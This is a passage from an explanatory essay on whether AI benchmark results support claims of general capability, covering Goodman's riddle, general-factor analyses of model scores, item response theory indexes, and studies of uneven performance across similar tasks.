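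Reynolds applies the riddle to AI evaluation. A system's success on a set of legal questions could mean that it is good at legal reasoning, that it can answer legal questions when the test supplies the relevant text, or that it recognises patterns in questions from familiar sources. These hypotheses all fit the test results, but they lead to different predictions about how the system will do when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding the current law. They are also much more plausible than the hypothesis that emeralds are grue.

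Adding mathematics, coding and spatial puzzles to a test set may not settle whether a system is generally capable. Reynolds points out that success on all of them is consistent with general capability but also with abilities that depend on familiar formats, short tasks, inputs that never change or material that resembles the training data. *OmniaBench* turns each domain into a simulated environment written in Python, with a common interface for its tools. Success in all 354 domains would fit the hypothesis that a system can handle any application, but also the hypothesis that it is good with well-described tools in a simulation. Success in a 355th domain built the same way would not distinguish between the two. The benchmark does weaken the explanation that success depends on short tasks, since many of its tasks involve long exchanges with a simulated user.

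Bayes' theorem makes the point exact. Let $G$ be the hypothesis of general ability, $N$ a narrower rival and $D$ the test results:

$$\frac{P(G \mid D)}{P(N \mid D)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(D \mid G)}{P(D \mid N)}$$

The last fraction measures how far the results favour $G$. Suppose $N$ is the hypothesis that a system does well only when the test supplies all the material it needs. If the tests in every domain supply that material and both hypotheses predict 90% success, the fraction is 1 however many domains are tested.

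### Ways to separate the rivals

One reply is that Goodman's riddle applies to all induction. A geologist who expects the next emerald to be green has no purely logical answer to it either, but geologists still make predictions. Goodman thought "green" was the better word for predictions because people had already used it in so many successful ones. Reynolds doesn't claim to solve the general problem of induction and notes that other philosophers put more weight on background theory and causes.

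This reply answers the claim that the riddle makes AI tests uniquely unreliable. It gives less support to the claim that an AI system is generally capable. Geologists have a theory of what gives emeralds their colour, and people have long experience of which human abilities go together. They have less experience of this with AI systems, which also change with each release.

A more practical reply is that testers can vary the conditions they think success may depend on. To test the rival hypothesis in the last example, they could give the system ten tasks in which it has to find the material itself. If $G$ still predicts 90% success and $N$ only 30%, eight successes would favour $G$ by a factor of about 134, assuming the results are independent. Those ten tasks would distinguish the hypotheses better than any number of domains in which the test supplies the text. Similarly, testers who suspect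 that success depends on short tasks can lengthen the tasks while keeping the subject the same.

Reynolds recommends such deliberate variation and, where possible, sampling the target cases directly. He applies this to a law firm's research assistant, whose range of tasks is narrow enough to sample. For a claim about all tasks, testers can reject one rival explanation after another, but they can't use the results to identify rivals they haven't thought of. Reynolds grants that evidence can accumulate. One study might show that success on benchmark mathematics carries over to new textbook problems, and another that success on coding exercises carries over to repairing real software. Together they would support a broader claim than either would alone, but not a claim about all tasks.

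Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, is more optimistic about coverage. He treats every possible test battery as a point in a space, with a distance $d$ between any two, and assumes that a system's score changes gradually from one point to the next. If $\Phi(B)$ is its score on battery $B$, there is some constant $L$ such that

$$|\Phi(B) - \Phi(B_i)| \le L \cdot d(B, B_i)$$

If $L$ is 2, the score on an untested battery must be within 0.10 of the score on a tested battery 0.05 away. Testers could then cover a whole region with enough well-spaced batteries and skip the rest.

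The conclusion follows if performance is as smooth as Chojecki assumes, but this assumption rules out the case that worries critics, in which a system fails suddenly on a task close to one it can do. Chojecki presents no data on whether the assumption holds. His measure of distance between batteries is also hard to use for untested ones, because it compares the distributions of scores that batteries produce. Chojecki himself doubts that any single standard test could capture progress towards AGI.

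### Generality without intelligence

Dhar and colleagues think much of the difficulty comes from the search for intelligence. They use *realism* for the belief that a single underlying trait explains success across tasks. They reject this belief as unnecessary, because overlap between the demands of different tasks could explain why a model that does well on one also does well on another. They also compare scores on the first two editions of ARC-AGI with LMArena, which ranks models by human preferences, and find that models with higher ARC-AGI scores don't reliably have higher preference scores.

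They would measure *generality* instead, meaning average performance over tasks weighted by $Q$. This avoids part of the problem Reynolds raises, because someone can report an average without saying whether general ability or several narrower abilities produced it. The average still applies to new tasks only if they come from the same $Q$.

Their theorems depend on this condition too. They argue that testing on $n$ tasks instead of one reduces the error by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, provided testers draw the tasks independently from $Q$. Using more tasks does help, but by less than their final formula implies. The formula merges two error terms from an earlier step in the proof, which makes it look as if more items per task can make up for having too few tasks.

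Dhar and colleagues also recognise that an average can hide important differences. Two systems may have the same average although one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore propose plotting a system's rate of success $\psi(h)$ against the difficulty $h$ of the tasks, and define generality in a second way, as the reciprocal of the spread of this curve:

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar{h})^2\, \psi(h)\, dh$$

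where $\bar{h}$ is the average difficulty of the tasks, weighted by the system's success on them. The idea is that a general system should succeed consistently up to some level of difficulty and then fail.

As written, the formula can give a more capable system a lower $\Gamma$. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder has a $\Gamma$ of about 1.22, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 10 has a $\Gamma$ of about 0.11. $\Gamma$ alone therefore doesn't measure general capability. The curve itself is more informative, and it doesn't change merely because a test has more hard tasks and fewer easy ones.

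The curve still depends on the mix of tasks at each level of difficulty. If all the coding and law tasks in the earlier example were equally hard, system A's success rate at that difficulty would be 78% with one mix and 62% with the other.

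## Correlation studies and the claim that any varied test will do

In the example of systems A and B, the weights decided the ranking because one system was better at coding and the other at law. The weights would rarely matter if systems that were better at coding were nearly always better at law and most other things too. Charles Spearman believed that human abilities were related in roughly this way, and researchers have since found a similar pattern in AI benchmark scores. If the pattern extended to every kind of task, testers wouldn't need a list of everything people might ask for, because a handful of varied tests would do.

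### Spearman's model

In 1904 Spearman found that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on others, even when the tests had little in common. Psychologists call this pattern, in which all the tests in a battery correlate positively, the *positive manifold*. Spearman explained it by splitting each score into two parts, one that depends on a general factor $g$ common to all the tests and one that is specific to the test:

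$$x_j = \lambda_j\, g + \sqrt{1-\lambda_j^2}\; s_j$$

Here $x_j$ is a person's score on test $j$ and $s_j$ is the specific part. Each variable has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the specific parts are unrelated to $g$ and to one another. The *loading* $\lambda_j$ is the correlation between the test and $g$. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so two tests with loadings of 0.7 should correlate at 0.49.

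In 1927 Spearman added a principle he called the *indifference of the indicator*. According to the psychologist Arthur Jensen's encyclopedia entry *General Intelligence Factor*, it means that an infinite variety of tests can measure $g$, whatever knowledge or skills they require. If the principle applied to AI, it would undermine premise 4 of the argument against fixed test sets, because a test of history and algebra could support a claim about repairing software even if it included no software tasks.

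Jensen puts a condition on this principle, saying that $g$ shows up to the extent that a test calls for relatively complex mental operations. In Spearman's 1904 data, as Tredoux (2025) points out, pupils' ability to tell musical pitches apart had a lower loading on $g$ than their results in classics. Even if a test's content does not matter, researchers still have to measure its loading.

### What a battery can predict

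If $k$ tests all have the loading $\lambda$, their average correlates with $g$ at

$$r_k = \sqrt{\frac{k\lambda^2}{1+(k-1)\lambda^2}}$$

The more tests there are, the more their specific parts cancel out. The table shows the result for tests with loadings of 0.7. It also shows how much of the variation in scores on a new task with the same loading would be explained by the average.

| Tests in the battery | Correlation of their average with $g$ | Variation explained on a new task |
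|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 24% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 41% |
| 20 | 0.975 | 47% |
| $g$ known perfectly | 1.00 | 49% |

Twenty tests predict scores on the new task nearly as well as perfect knowledge of $g$ would, but even perfect knowledge would leave 51% of the variation in those scores unexplained. If scores follow a normal distribution, a system one standard deviation above average in $g$ still has about a one in six chance of scoring below average on that task.

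The model predicts an average over many new tasks much better, because specific strengths and weaknesses largely cancel there too. Any weighting spread over enough tasks would then produce almost the same ranking of systems. This answers the problem of choosing weights, at least for someone who wants to know which system is better overall. It is less useful to a hospital that wants to know whether a system can summarise patients' records.

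Correlations also only compare systems with one another. If every system were equally bad at planning a building project, their scores on it would not vary, so they could not correlate with anything and the shared weakness would not appear in the analysis. A high score on the general factor means that a system is ahead of the others in the comparison, not that it meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which compares systems with people.

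### The evidence from people

A loading of 0.7 is realistic for human tests. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between cognitive tests in people at 0.45 to 0.50, which is about what loadings of 0.7 would produce. The general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

The best evidence for the indifference of the indicator comes from comparing whole test batteries. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a 2004 study by Johnson and colleagues of batteries that different people had built independently to measure seemingly different abilities. The general factors from these batteries correlated above 0.95, so the choice of broad battery seems to make little difference when estimating $g$ in people.

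The breadth of the battery matters because some tests correlate with each other more than $g$ can explain, as psychologists found soon after Spearman proposed his model. Jensen calls the additional dimensions *group factors* and lists verbal comprehension, spatial visualization and number among the best established. Suppose every test in a battery is verbal, with a loading of 0.7 on $g$ and 0.4 on a verbal factor. As testers add more such tests, the parts specific to each test average out, but the verbal part remains. The total score's correlation with $g$ can therefore never exceed $0.7/\sqrt{0.49+0.16}$, or about 0.87. Adding items from the same 20 kinds of office task is limited in the same way.

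### Thomson's overlapping elements

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed, at first with dice, that Spearman's pattern of correlations could arise without a single general ability. In his *sampling theory*, the mind contains many small elements, which he called bonds. They might be inherited traits, pieces of information or habits of thought. Each test draws on some of these bonds, and two tests correlate because they share some.

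Suppose there are 1,000 bonds and each test uses a random 490. Any two tests will share about 240, so their correlation is 240 divided by 490, or 0.49. In general, if test $j$ uses a fraction $p_j$ of the bonds and test $k$ a fraction $p_k$, the expected correlation is

$$r_{jk} = \frac{p_j\,p_k\,N}{\sqrt{p_jN}\,\sqrt{p_kN}} = \sqrt{p_j\,p_k}$$

where $N$ is the total number of bonds. A test that uses 49% of the bonds behaves exactly like one with a loading of 0.7 in Spearman's model. Correlations alone therefore cannot tell the two explanations apart.

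Tredoux sides with Spearman. He argues that a pool of elements that can contribute to any test is simply general ability divided into parts, and that Thomson built the loadings into his model by assuming that some tests use more of the pool than others. These are fair criticisms of the model as Thomson wrote it. According to Tredoux, Jensen considered the theory too vague to falsify directly.

For AI testing, the two explanations lead to the same predictions as long as new tasks draw on the same pool, but they could differ for a task that depends on something outside it. Tests of history and law, for example, might correlate across language models because both require recalling facts and reading a passage closely. If so, Thomson's view gives no reason to expect a correlation with work that requires neither. Spearman's view gives more reason to expect one, since any complex task should draw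 on $g$, though a tester would still need to find out how much.

### General factors in benchmark scores

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in language models using public results from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models, many of them slight variants of others. They removed near-duplicates by comparing the models' characteristics, names and numbers of parameters (the values a model learns in training), which left 591. Each model had scores on 12 tests meant to cover reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge.

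All 66 correlations between the tests were positive. They averaged 0.73, well above the figure for people, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. This implies a typical loading of about 0.81, so knowing the factor perfectly would explain about 66% of the variation on a new task with that loading. Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but that model failed. After exploring the data, they settled on a model with a general factor and one additional factor for knowledge and reading.

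They called the factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence, partly because every test used text and none measured spatial ability, and partly because language models may have acquired expertise in familiar material without being able to solve novel problems. They left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement. If it reflects achievement, the correlations could come from what developers have trained their models to do, and would be a weak basis for predicting how the models will do on work they weren't trained for.

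Other collections of models and tests give similar results. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for another collection, although as many as three factors explained more variation than they would in random data.

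Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed individual answers from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They repeatedly drew different sets of items and kept finding a strong general factor, but this factor did not explain everything the items had in common. The best statistical model also had a separate factor for each benchmark, and even then some items were more closely related than it predicted.

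When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, the order of the best models also differed from the leaderboard's. Across all the models, the two rankings correlated at 0.86, and about 90% of the leaderboard's top 1%, a group of roughly forty models, stayed within the top tenth. But only one of them stayed in the top 1%. A buyer choosing among the leading models can't assume that both rankings would lead to the same choice.

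### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer examined whether the general factor had changed as developers built different kinds of models. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though many scores were missing. He calculated the *first principal component*, the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variation. On four tests of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The figure was 80% for models released over the following six months and 64% for a later group that included reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

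The last group had only four models. If four models had random scores on four tests, the first component would still account for about 60% of the variation on average, so 64% is little evidence of a general factor in this group. Such a small group also doesn't establish that the factor has weakened among reasoning models in general. Krakauer thinks a second factor may be emerging, separating deep search from broad recall, but he says that four models cannot confirm it.

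Krakauer's comparison of two earlier groups of seven models on five tests is more informative. The share fell from 92% to 77%, which he attributes to specialization, as developers began to build models in different ways.

### Turning many tests into one number

The general factor is also the idea behind indexes that combine many benchmarks. Many of these use *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate how able the test-takers are and how hard the items are at the same time. In a common version, the probability that system $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

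$$P_{ij} = c_j + \frac{1-c_j}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

The system's ability is $\theta_i$ and the item's difficulty is $b_j$. The *discrimination* $a_j$ determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and $c_j$ is the chance of guessing correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets $c_j$ at 0.25 for a four-option question and at 0 for a free-response question.

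On a free-response item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, a system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and one with an ability of −1 has a 27% chance. With a discrimination of 3, the chances would be 95% and 5%, so the item would separate the two systems much better.

Testers can compare systems that took different tests. If one model took only an old test, another only a new one, and a third both, the third model's results would put the two tests on the same scale. Testers can therefore replace benchmarks that have become too easy and still compare new systems with old ones. This partly answers the complaint about fixed test sets, because the set of tests can change while the scale stays the same. The method works only if the old and new tests measure the same ability.

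The research organization Epoch AI uses item response theory for its Epoch Capabilities Index. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that Epoch calibrated the index with data from about 165 models and fixed GPT-5's score at 150. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) puts Astra at 167. The 17-point difference has no direct practical meaning because, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* points out, Epoch does not tie the scale to anything people can interpret outside the index, such as how long a task takes a person. In exchange, the index can combine many different benchmarks.

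Epoch's index agrees fairly well with a ranking from a different mix of benchmarks. *Messier* (2026) describes a simpler statistical model of ability and difficulty, fitted to a separate collection of results. Its ranking of 74 AI models correlated with Epoch's at 0.84. Spearman would have expected a correlation like this, although it is lower than the 0.95 for human test batteries, which is a correlation between estimated factors rather than rankings.

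An index like this is less able to reflect an ability that doesn't correlate with the others. In the version of the model without guessing, a system's estimated ability depends on the sum of its correct answers, each weighted by the item's discrimination. An item with a discrimination of 2 counts ten times as much as one with 0.2. Items have high discrimination when the systems that succeed on them also succeed on most of the rest. Suppose an index consisted mostly of coding and mathematics tests, with one test of negotiating contracts. If the best coders were not the best negotiators, the negotiation test would have little influence on the index, however much a user cared about negotiation. Nobody has to choose the weights directly, but they depend largely on which benchmarks are included.

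Gringras and Salahshoor used the index to measure how outdated the models in published research were, and found that the median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one available at the time. They do not conclude that better models would have changed the papers' results. To find out whether a model with a higher index would diagnose patients more accurately, someone would have to repeat the test with that model.

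### How the choice of models affects the correlations

Correlations between tests depend on how much the test-takers differ. Two tests that each have a loading of 0.7 on $g$ correlate at 0.49. In a group whose members differ only half as much in $g$, the same two tests correlate at 0.19. A collection that ranges from tiny models to the latest commercial ones will therefore show a stronger general factor than a group of close competitors. This could explain some of the decline that Krakauer found, if the models in his later group differed less in general ability.

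Progress over time can make scores on two tests correlate even when they are unrelated among models from the same year. Suppose the average score on both a coding test and a law test is 30 for the first year's models, 50 for the second year's and 70 for the third's. Within each year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5, and coding scores are uncorrelated with law scores. Pooling the three years gives a correlation of 0.91. It reflects newer models' improvement in both subjects, but it would mislead a buyer choosing among this year's models.

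Krakauer checked for this by removing the release-date trend from each benchmark's scores. For 19 models on five tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All the correlations remained positive and still averaged 0.71, so progress over time inflated the factor but did not create it.

Size matters in a similar way, because larger models tend to do better on most tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard. After Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's number of parameters could predict, the average fell to 0.48, which is still about as strong as the correlation between human tests.

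Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. In the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In a model that transformed the scores with a logistic curve and also allowed for size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. The transformation alone gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so changing the scale of the scores seems to have been enough to split the dominant factor.

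The general factor may also still have been present, since Kearns's model lets the factors correlate with one another. According to Jensen, psychologists had the same difficulty with Louis Thurstone's methods, in which $g$ seemed to disappear among several correlated abilities but reappeared when they analysed the correlations between those abilities. The share of variation that a general factor explains depends partly on how the analyst sets up the calculation.

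Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on the leaderboard are modified versions of a few base models, so they are not independent cases. Counting them separately makes the results look more precise than they are and gives the most popular model families more influence. This doesn't seem to explain Ilić and Gignac's findings, since they got very similar results from samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models. But even the 591 models may share training data and methods, and removing near-duplicates wouldn't change that.

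### How the choice of tests affects them

Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Three of the nine used questions from the same elementary mathematics section. Some of the scores on history, ethics and health correlated at 0.94 or more, which may reflect the shared format as much as general ability. Ilić and Gignac also dropped items that did not correlate positively with the other items in the same test. This is normal practice in psychological testing, but it removes some of the evidence that abilities can diverge.

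Adding even one benchmark can change the results. Krakauer's first component accounted for 90% of the variation on five tests but only about 62% when he added MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Coding had one of the highest weights in the component on five tests and by far the lowest on six. Only nine models had scores on all six tests, compared with 19 on the first five, so the different set of models may explain part of these changes.

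A strong factor may also reflect similarity among the tests more than a general ability in the models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% figure both as evidence of general capability and as a limitation of current benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. A few benchmarks are enough if models really have a general ability, but testers need different ones if the benchmarks are merely alike.

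### Tasks that the tests leave out

Correlations between existing tests can't show how strongly an untested kind of task loads on the common factor. Benchmark makers don't choose tasks at random, and they have good reason to prefer tasks that a program can score quickly and consistently. Even if such tasks correlate strongly with one another, the correlation may not extend to tasks such as settling a dispute between colleagues or running a project for a month, though these studies don't show that it fails to.

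There is some evidence that scores on one set of tasks can predict performance on another task. Kearns set aside each of the 19 kinds of task in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to learn how the estimates related to it, and predicted the top 20%. The mean squared error was 1.16 with Kearns's own method and 1.47 with an existing one based on principal components, a difference that was not statistically significant. Predictions from model size alone had an error of 3.56, so results on the other tasks contained useful information that size did not. But the missing task always came from the same benchmark as the others, and the method needed a large set of scores on it before it could predict anything.

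Training can also improve one ability at the expense of another. Hardy and colleagues separated the general factor from what was specific to each benchmark and compared models tuned in different ways. Several kinds of tuning were associated with better instruction-following but worse results on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Two models with the same general score could therefore differ in both abilities, and a developer who tuned a model for one kind of work might weaken it at another without changing its average much. Performance can also be uneven across tasks that look alike, which is known as jaggedness.

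The correlation studies weaken premise 4 by showing that a test can support claims about tasks it doesn't contain, even without random sampling. If testers measured a new kind of task across a wide range of systems and found a high loading, they could use cheaper tests to predict how later systems would rank on it. They would need to recheck the relationship periodically, since developers keep changing how they train their models. Testers can't make such predictions for a kind of task that no system has been given, because they don't know its loading.

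## Experiments on uneven performance across similar tasks

Testers who use a score as evidence about untested tasks usually assume that a system will perform similarly on similar tasks. If it summarised one patient's record well, they expect it to summarise the next patient's well too. This reasoning is risky when performance is uneven, because the system may fail on a record that looks much like the first.

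Random sampling still works when performance is uneven across similar tasks, because Hoeffding's inequality holds however performance varies from task to task. Unevenness causes problems for testers who have no sampling frame and must infer performance on untested tasks from results on similar ones, and for users who care about one particular task instead of the average.

Unevenness between domains is the easiest kind to detect, because testers can include each domain they care about. GPT-6 Astra, for example, leads in ARC-AGI-3's games but has weaker results on office work. Unevenness between similar tasks in one domain is harder to find, because a test can't include every task. A system might draft one contract clause well and a similar one badly. A system may also answer the same question differently when someone rewords it or puts other text in front of it. If so, a correct answer to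 a test item is weak evidence that the system would answer it correctly in another setting.

### An experiment with consultants

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues reported a field experiment with management consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). According to Gans's summary in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks but worsened it on others that appeared similar.

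The experiment measured people working with AI, so the system's errors alone don't explain the losses. Consultants could discard a bad answer if they recognised it. The losses therefore suggest that they often could not tell which tasks the system would get wrong, even though they knew the work.

That result no longer shows which particular tasks models can do, because each new model succeeds and fails on different ones. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, item by item. Most items showed no reliable change (78.7% for Llama and 72.0% for Qwen), largely because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. The items that did change reliably included many gains and many losses, and the changes were large, with success rates typically moving by 0.50 for Llama and 0.90 for Qwen. The average score improved only slightly because the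 losses offset most of the gains. These are older open models, but the comparison shows why a user can't assume that an upgraded model will still succeed at everything the previous version did.

### Gans's model of hidden gaps

Gans, an economist, models mathematically how a system can be good on average but hard to rely on. He places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task $x$ is a number, $Y(x)$. The answers change randomly along the line, and the variance of the difference between two answers equals the distance between their tasks.

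The system knows the correct answer at scattered points. Between two neighbouring points $a$ and $b$ it draws a straight line and reads off its answer. Its expected squared error there is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. In a gap 2 units long, it peaks at 0.5 and averages 0.33. In a gap 8 units long, it peaks at 2 and averages 1.33.

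Users spend more time in long gaps because long gaps contain more tasks. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the distance, so the average span beneath a person crossing the bridge is 6.8 metres. If the known points lie at random with density $\lambda$, the average gap is $1/\lambda$, but the average gap around a random task is $2/\lambda$. A benchmark that gave every gap equal weight would report an average error of $1/(6\lambda)$, half of what users experience.

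Gans thinks that benchmarks often favour areas the system handles well. This bias comes from the task mix, and testers can remove it by sampling tasks in the same proportions as users bring them.

Doubling the density of known points shortens the two spans to 1 and 4 metres and halves every error, but users still spend 80% of their time on the longer spans. Gans concludes that scaling up a model improves its average performance without removing jaggedness.

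That is true of relative unevenness, but users often care whether errors stay within a fixed tolerance. Suppose a user can accept an expected squared error of up to 1. About 57% of tasks exceed that limit with the original spans, all of them towards the middle of the long gaps, and none do with the shorter spans. When the known points are random, a few long gaps always remain, so unacceptable errors become rarer but don't disappear. Because they are rarer, users have fewer chances to learn where they occur.

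### What nearby successes teach

Gans's user can't see the gaps and has to learn about them by checking the system's work. Let $\mu(x)$ be the error the user expects on task $x$. After checking a different task $x'$ and observing an error of $y$, the user revises this to

$$\mu_{\text{new}}(x) = \mu(x) + \frac{k(x,x')}{k(x',x')+\sigma_n^2}\,\big(y-\mu(x')\big)$$

Here $k(x,x')$ measures how closely the user believes reliability on the two tasks is related, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise in the check. Suppose $k(x',x')$ is 1, the noise is 0.25 and the observed error is 0.5 lower than expected. The expected error then falls by 0.32 for a task the user considers very similar, with $k(x,x')$ at 0.8, and by 0.04 for a task with $k(x,x')$ at 0.1.

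The calculation relies on the user's judgment of which tasks are similar, but the system may not perform similarly on those tasks. A lawyer who sees two clauses as nearly identical will transfer trust from one to the other, even if the system handles them quite differently. More successes on the familiar clause would only increase that trust.

Learning also gets much slower as more features of a task affect reliability. Gans gives an upper bound on the uncertainty that remains when a user always checks the task they are least sure about. If reliability varies unevenly along one feature, this bound can halve when the number of checks quadruples. With ten features and the same unevenness, halving it requires multiplying the number of checks by about 2,000. This favours narrow, repetitive work, where a user can learn which requests are safe. It also helps explain why people may miss improvements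 in a new model, since they won't discover that it can now do a task they have stopped giving it.

Gans's model is theoretical and includes no data on how actual systems' errors are distributed. It also doesn't produce sudden drops in reliability, because the formula for $\sigma^2(x)$ implies that the expected squared errors on two tasks never differ by more than the distance between the tasks. Chojecki assumes this kind of gradual change when he argues that well-spaced tests can cover a region. The model explains why hidden gaps surprise users, but not why a system would succeed on one task and fail on its immediate neighbour.

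### A partly learned step

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) looked for the source of such failures in a task where every step is known. A board has five slots, and four weights go into them each round. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weight in each slot. The upper layer uses only the total in slot 1, which counts as low at 12 or less, high at 24 or more, and neutral in between.

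A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the mode is off, the next board has a 50% chance of being low and a 25% chance of being high. When the mode is on, these two chances are swapped. To predict these chances correctly, a network has to classify the current total and retain information about earlier boards.

Tsiokos trained small networks only on the final predictions, without giving them the totals. Their average error was at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 for a predictor that knew the current board perfectly but ignored the past. He then tested them on specially constructed histories, such as a high board followed by several neutral ones. Their worst predictions were off by about 0.25, as large an error as confusing one mode with the other.

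The networks had learned the lower layer unevenly. A simple classifier could read the slot 1 total from their internal state for 97–98% of boards, but the totals of the other slots for only 5–10%. Even with slot 1, the networks made errors near the cutoffs. In a later set of three networks, 433 of the 473 misclassified boards had a slot 1 total of 11 to 13 or 23 to 25, although fewer than 4% of all boards have such totals.

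A tester who saw only boards and predictions would find this pattern erratic, because totals of 12 and 13 are almost the same and equally easy for anyone who can add. A tester who knew the rule would check the cutoffs first.

Tsiokos tested whether the addition step was contributing to the failures. He took three networks that he had also trained to output the totals and fed those totals into the prediction. Misclassified boards fell from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39, respectively. The training data stayed the same, so gaps in coverage, which cause the uneven performance in Gans's model, can't be the whole explanation.

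The networks also had problems beyond the addition step. Three networks that received the exact totals in a convenient format misclassified at most two boards, but two of them still failed another test of their predictions. In a separate diagnosis of 42 failed histories, Tsiokos linked 20 to misreading the current board and could not explain 19. He used networks of about 40,000 parameters, one family of tasks and three runs per condition. We don't yet know whether language models fail for similar reasons, and this is harder to study because nobody has a list of the steps they need.

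### The same question with irrelevant text

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested eight language models on questions from four benchmarks, with and without irrelevant text. The irrelevant text was about 10,000 tokens of made-up words placed before the question. Each model answered each question 20 times without this text and 20 times with it, using ten different passages.

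Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in a model's success rate on question $i$. The change in its benchmark score is the average of the $\Delta_i$, in which gains and losses cancel. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the size of the changes, ignoring their direction:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

Across the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, Reynolds found a median net change of 0.0068, less than one percentage point, and a median instability of 0.0678, about ten times as large.

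Some of that instability is luck. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, its success rates in two sets of 20 attempts will differ by about 0.13 on average even when nothing has changed. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise and subtracted it, and the corrected figures have a median of about 0.04, still roughly six times the net change.

Performance on most questions hardly changed. The tenth of questions where it improved most and the tenth where it declined most accounted for 88.3% of the total change. For Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA's science questions, the average score fell by only 3 points, but success on the worst-affected tenth fell by 53.

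When Zhang and colleagues compared separate halves of one model's attempts, largely the same questions were affected in both, with an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. The correlation between models was zero. Testers therefore can't simply remove a set of fragile questions, because a question that is fragile for one model may be stable for another. But this may depend on the test. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) examines questions about supplied documents and finds that models' most unstable questions overlap nearly nine times as much as expected by chance, though some of that overlap may come from the infrastructure that runs the models.

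Newer models can be more stable. On MMLU-Pro, corrected instability was 4.3 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.4 for GPT-5.5. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reason through each question step by step, its instability fell to 1.3 points, and the loss on its worst-affected tenth fell from 19.7 points to 6.4. The main experiment ran models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so its results probably overstate the problem for people who use reasoning models. Even at high reasoning effort, though, GPT-5.4 sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule after reading irrelevant text.

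A higher average score doesn't guarantee greater stability. The version of Google's Gemma-4-12B trained to follow instructions scored 78.5% on the older benchmark MMLU, compared with 58.5% for the base version. But it also lost more on its worst-affected tenth, 40.7 points compared with 24.5, which a buyer could not tell from the average scores alone.

Adding the extra text changed GPT-5.5's average score by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, so the average without the text was a good estimate of the average with it. The results cast more doubt on the assumption that a system which answered a question correctly in a test will also answer it correctly at the end of a long conversation.

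### Predicting success from an item's demands

Jaggedness might partly depend on how people describe tasks. University mathematics and simple addition both count as mathematics, and a person who passes a university mathematics exam can almost certainly do simple addition. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks in more detail by rating what each item demands.

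The ADeLe (annotated demand levels) battery contains 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. A language model rates each item on 18 scales, following written rubrics. A rating of 0 means the item makes no demand of that kind, and 5 or more means a very high demand. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how much work it takes. Ten easy sums scored as a single item, for instance, give more chances for error than one sum but require no better grasp of arithmetic.

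Zhou and colleagues then estimate a system's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In their example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item demands 4 on the second scale and the system's ability there is only 2. An average score would not show this mismatch.

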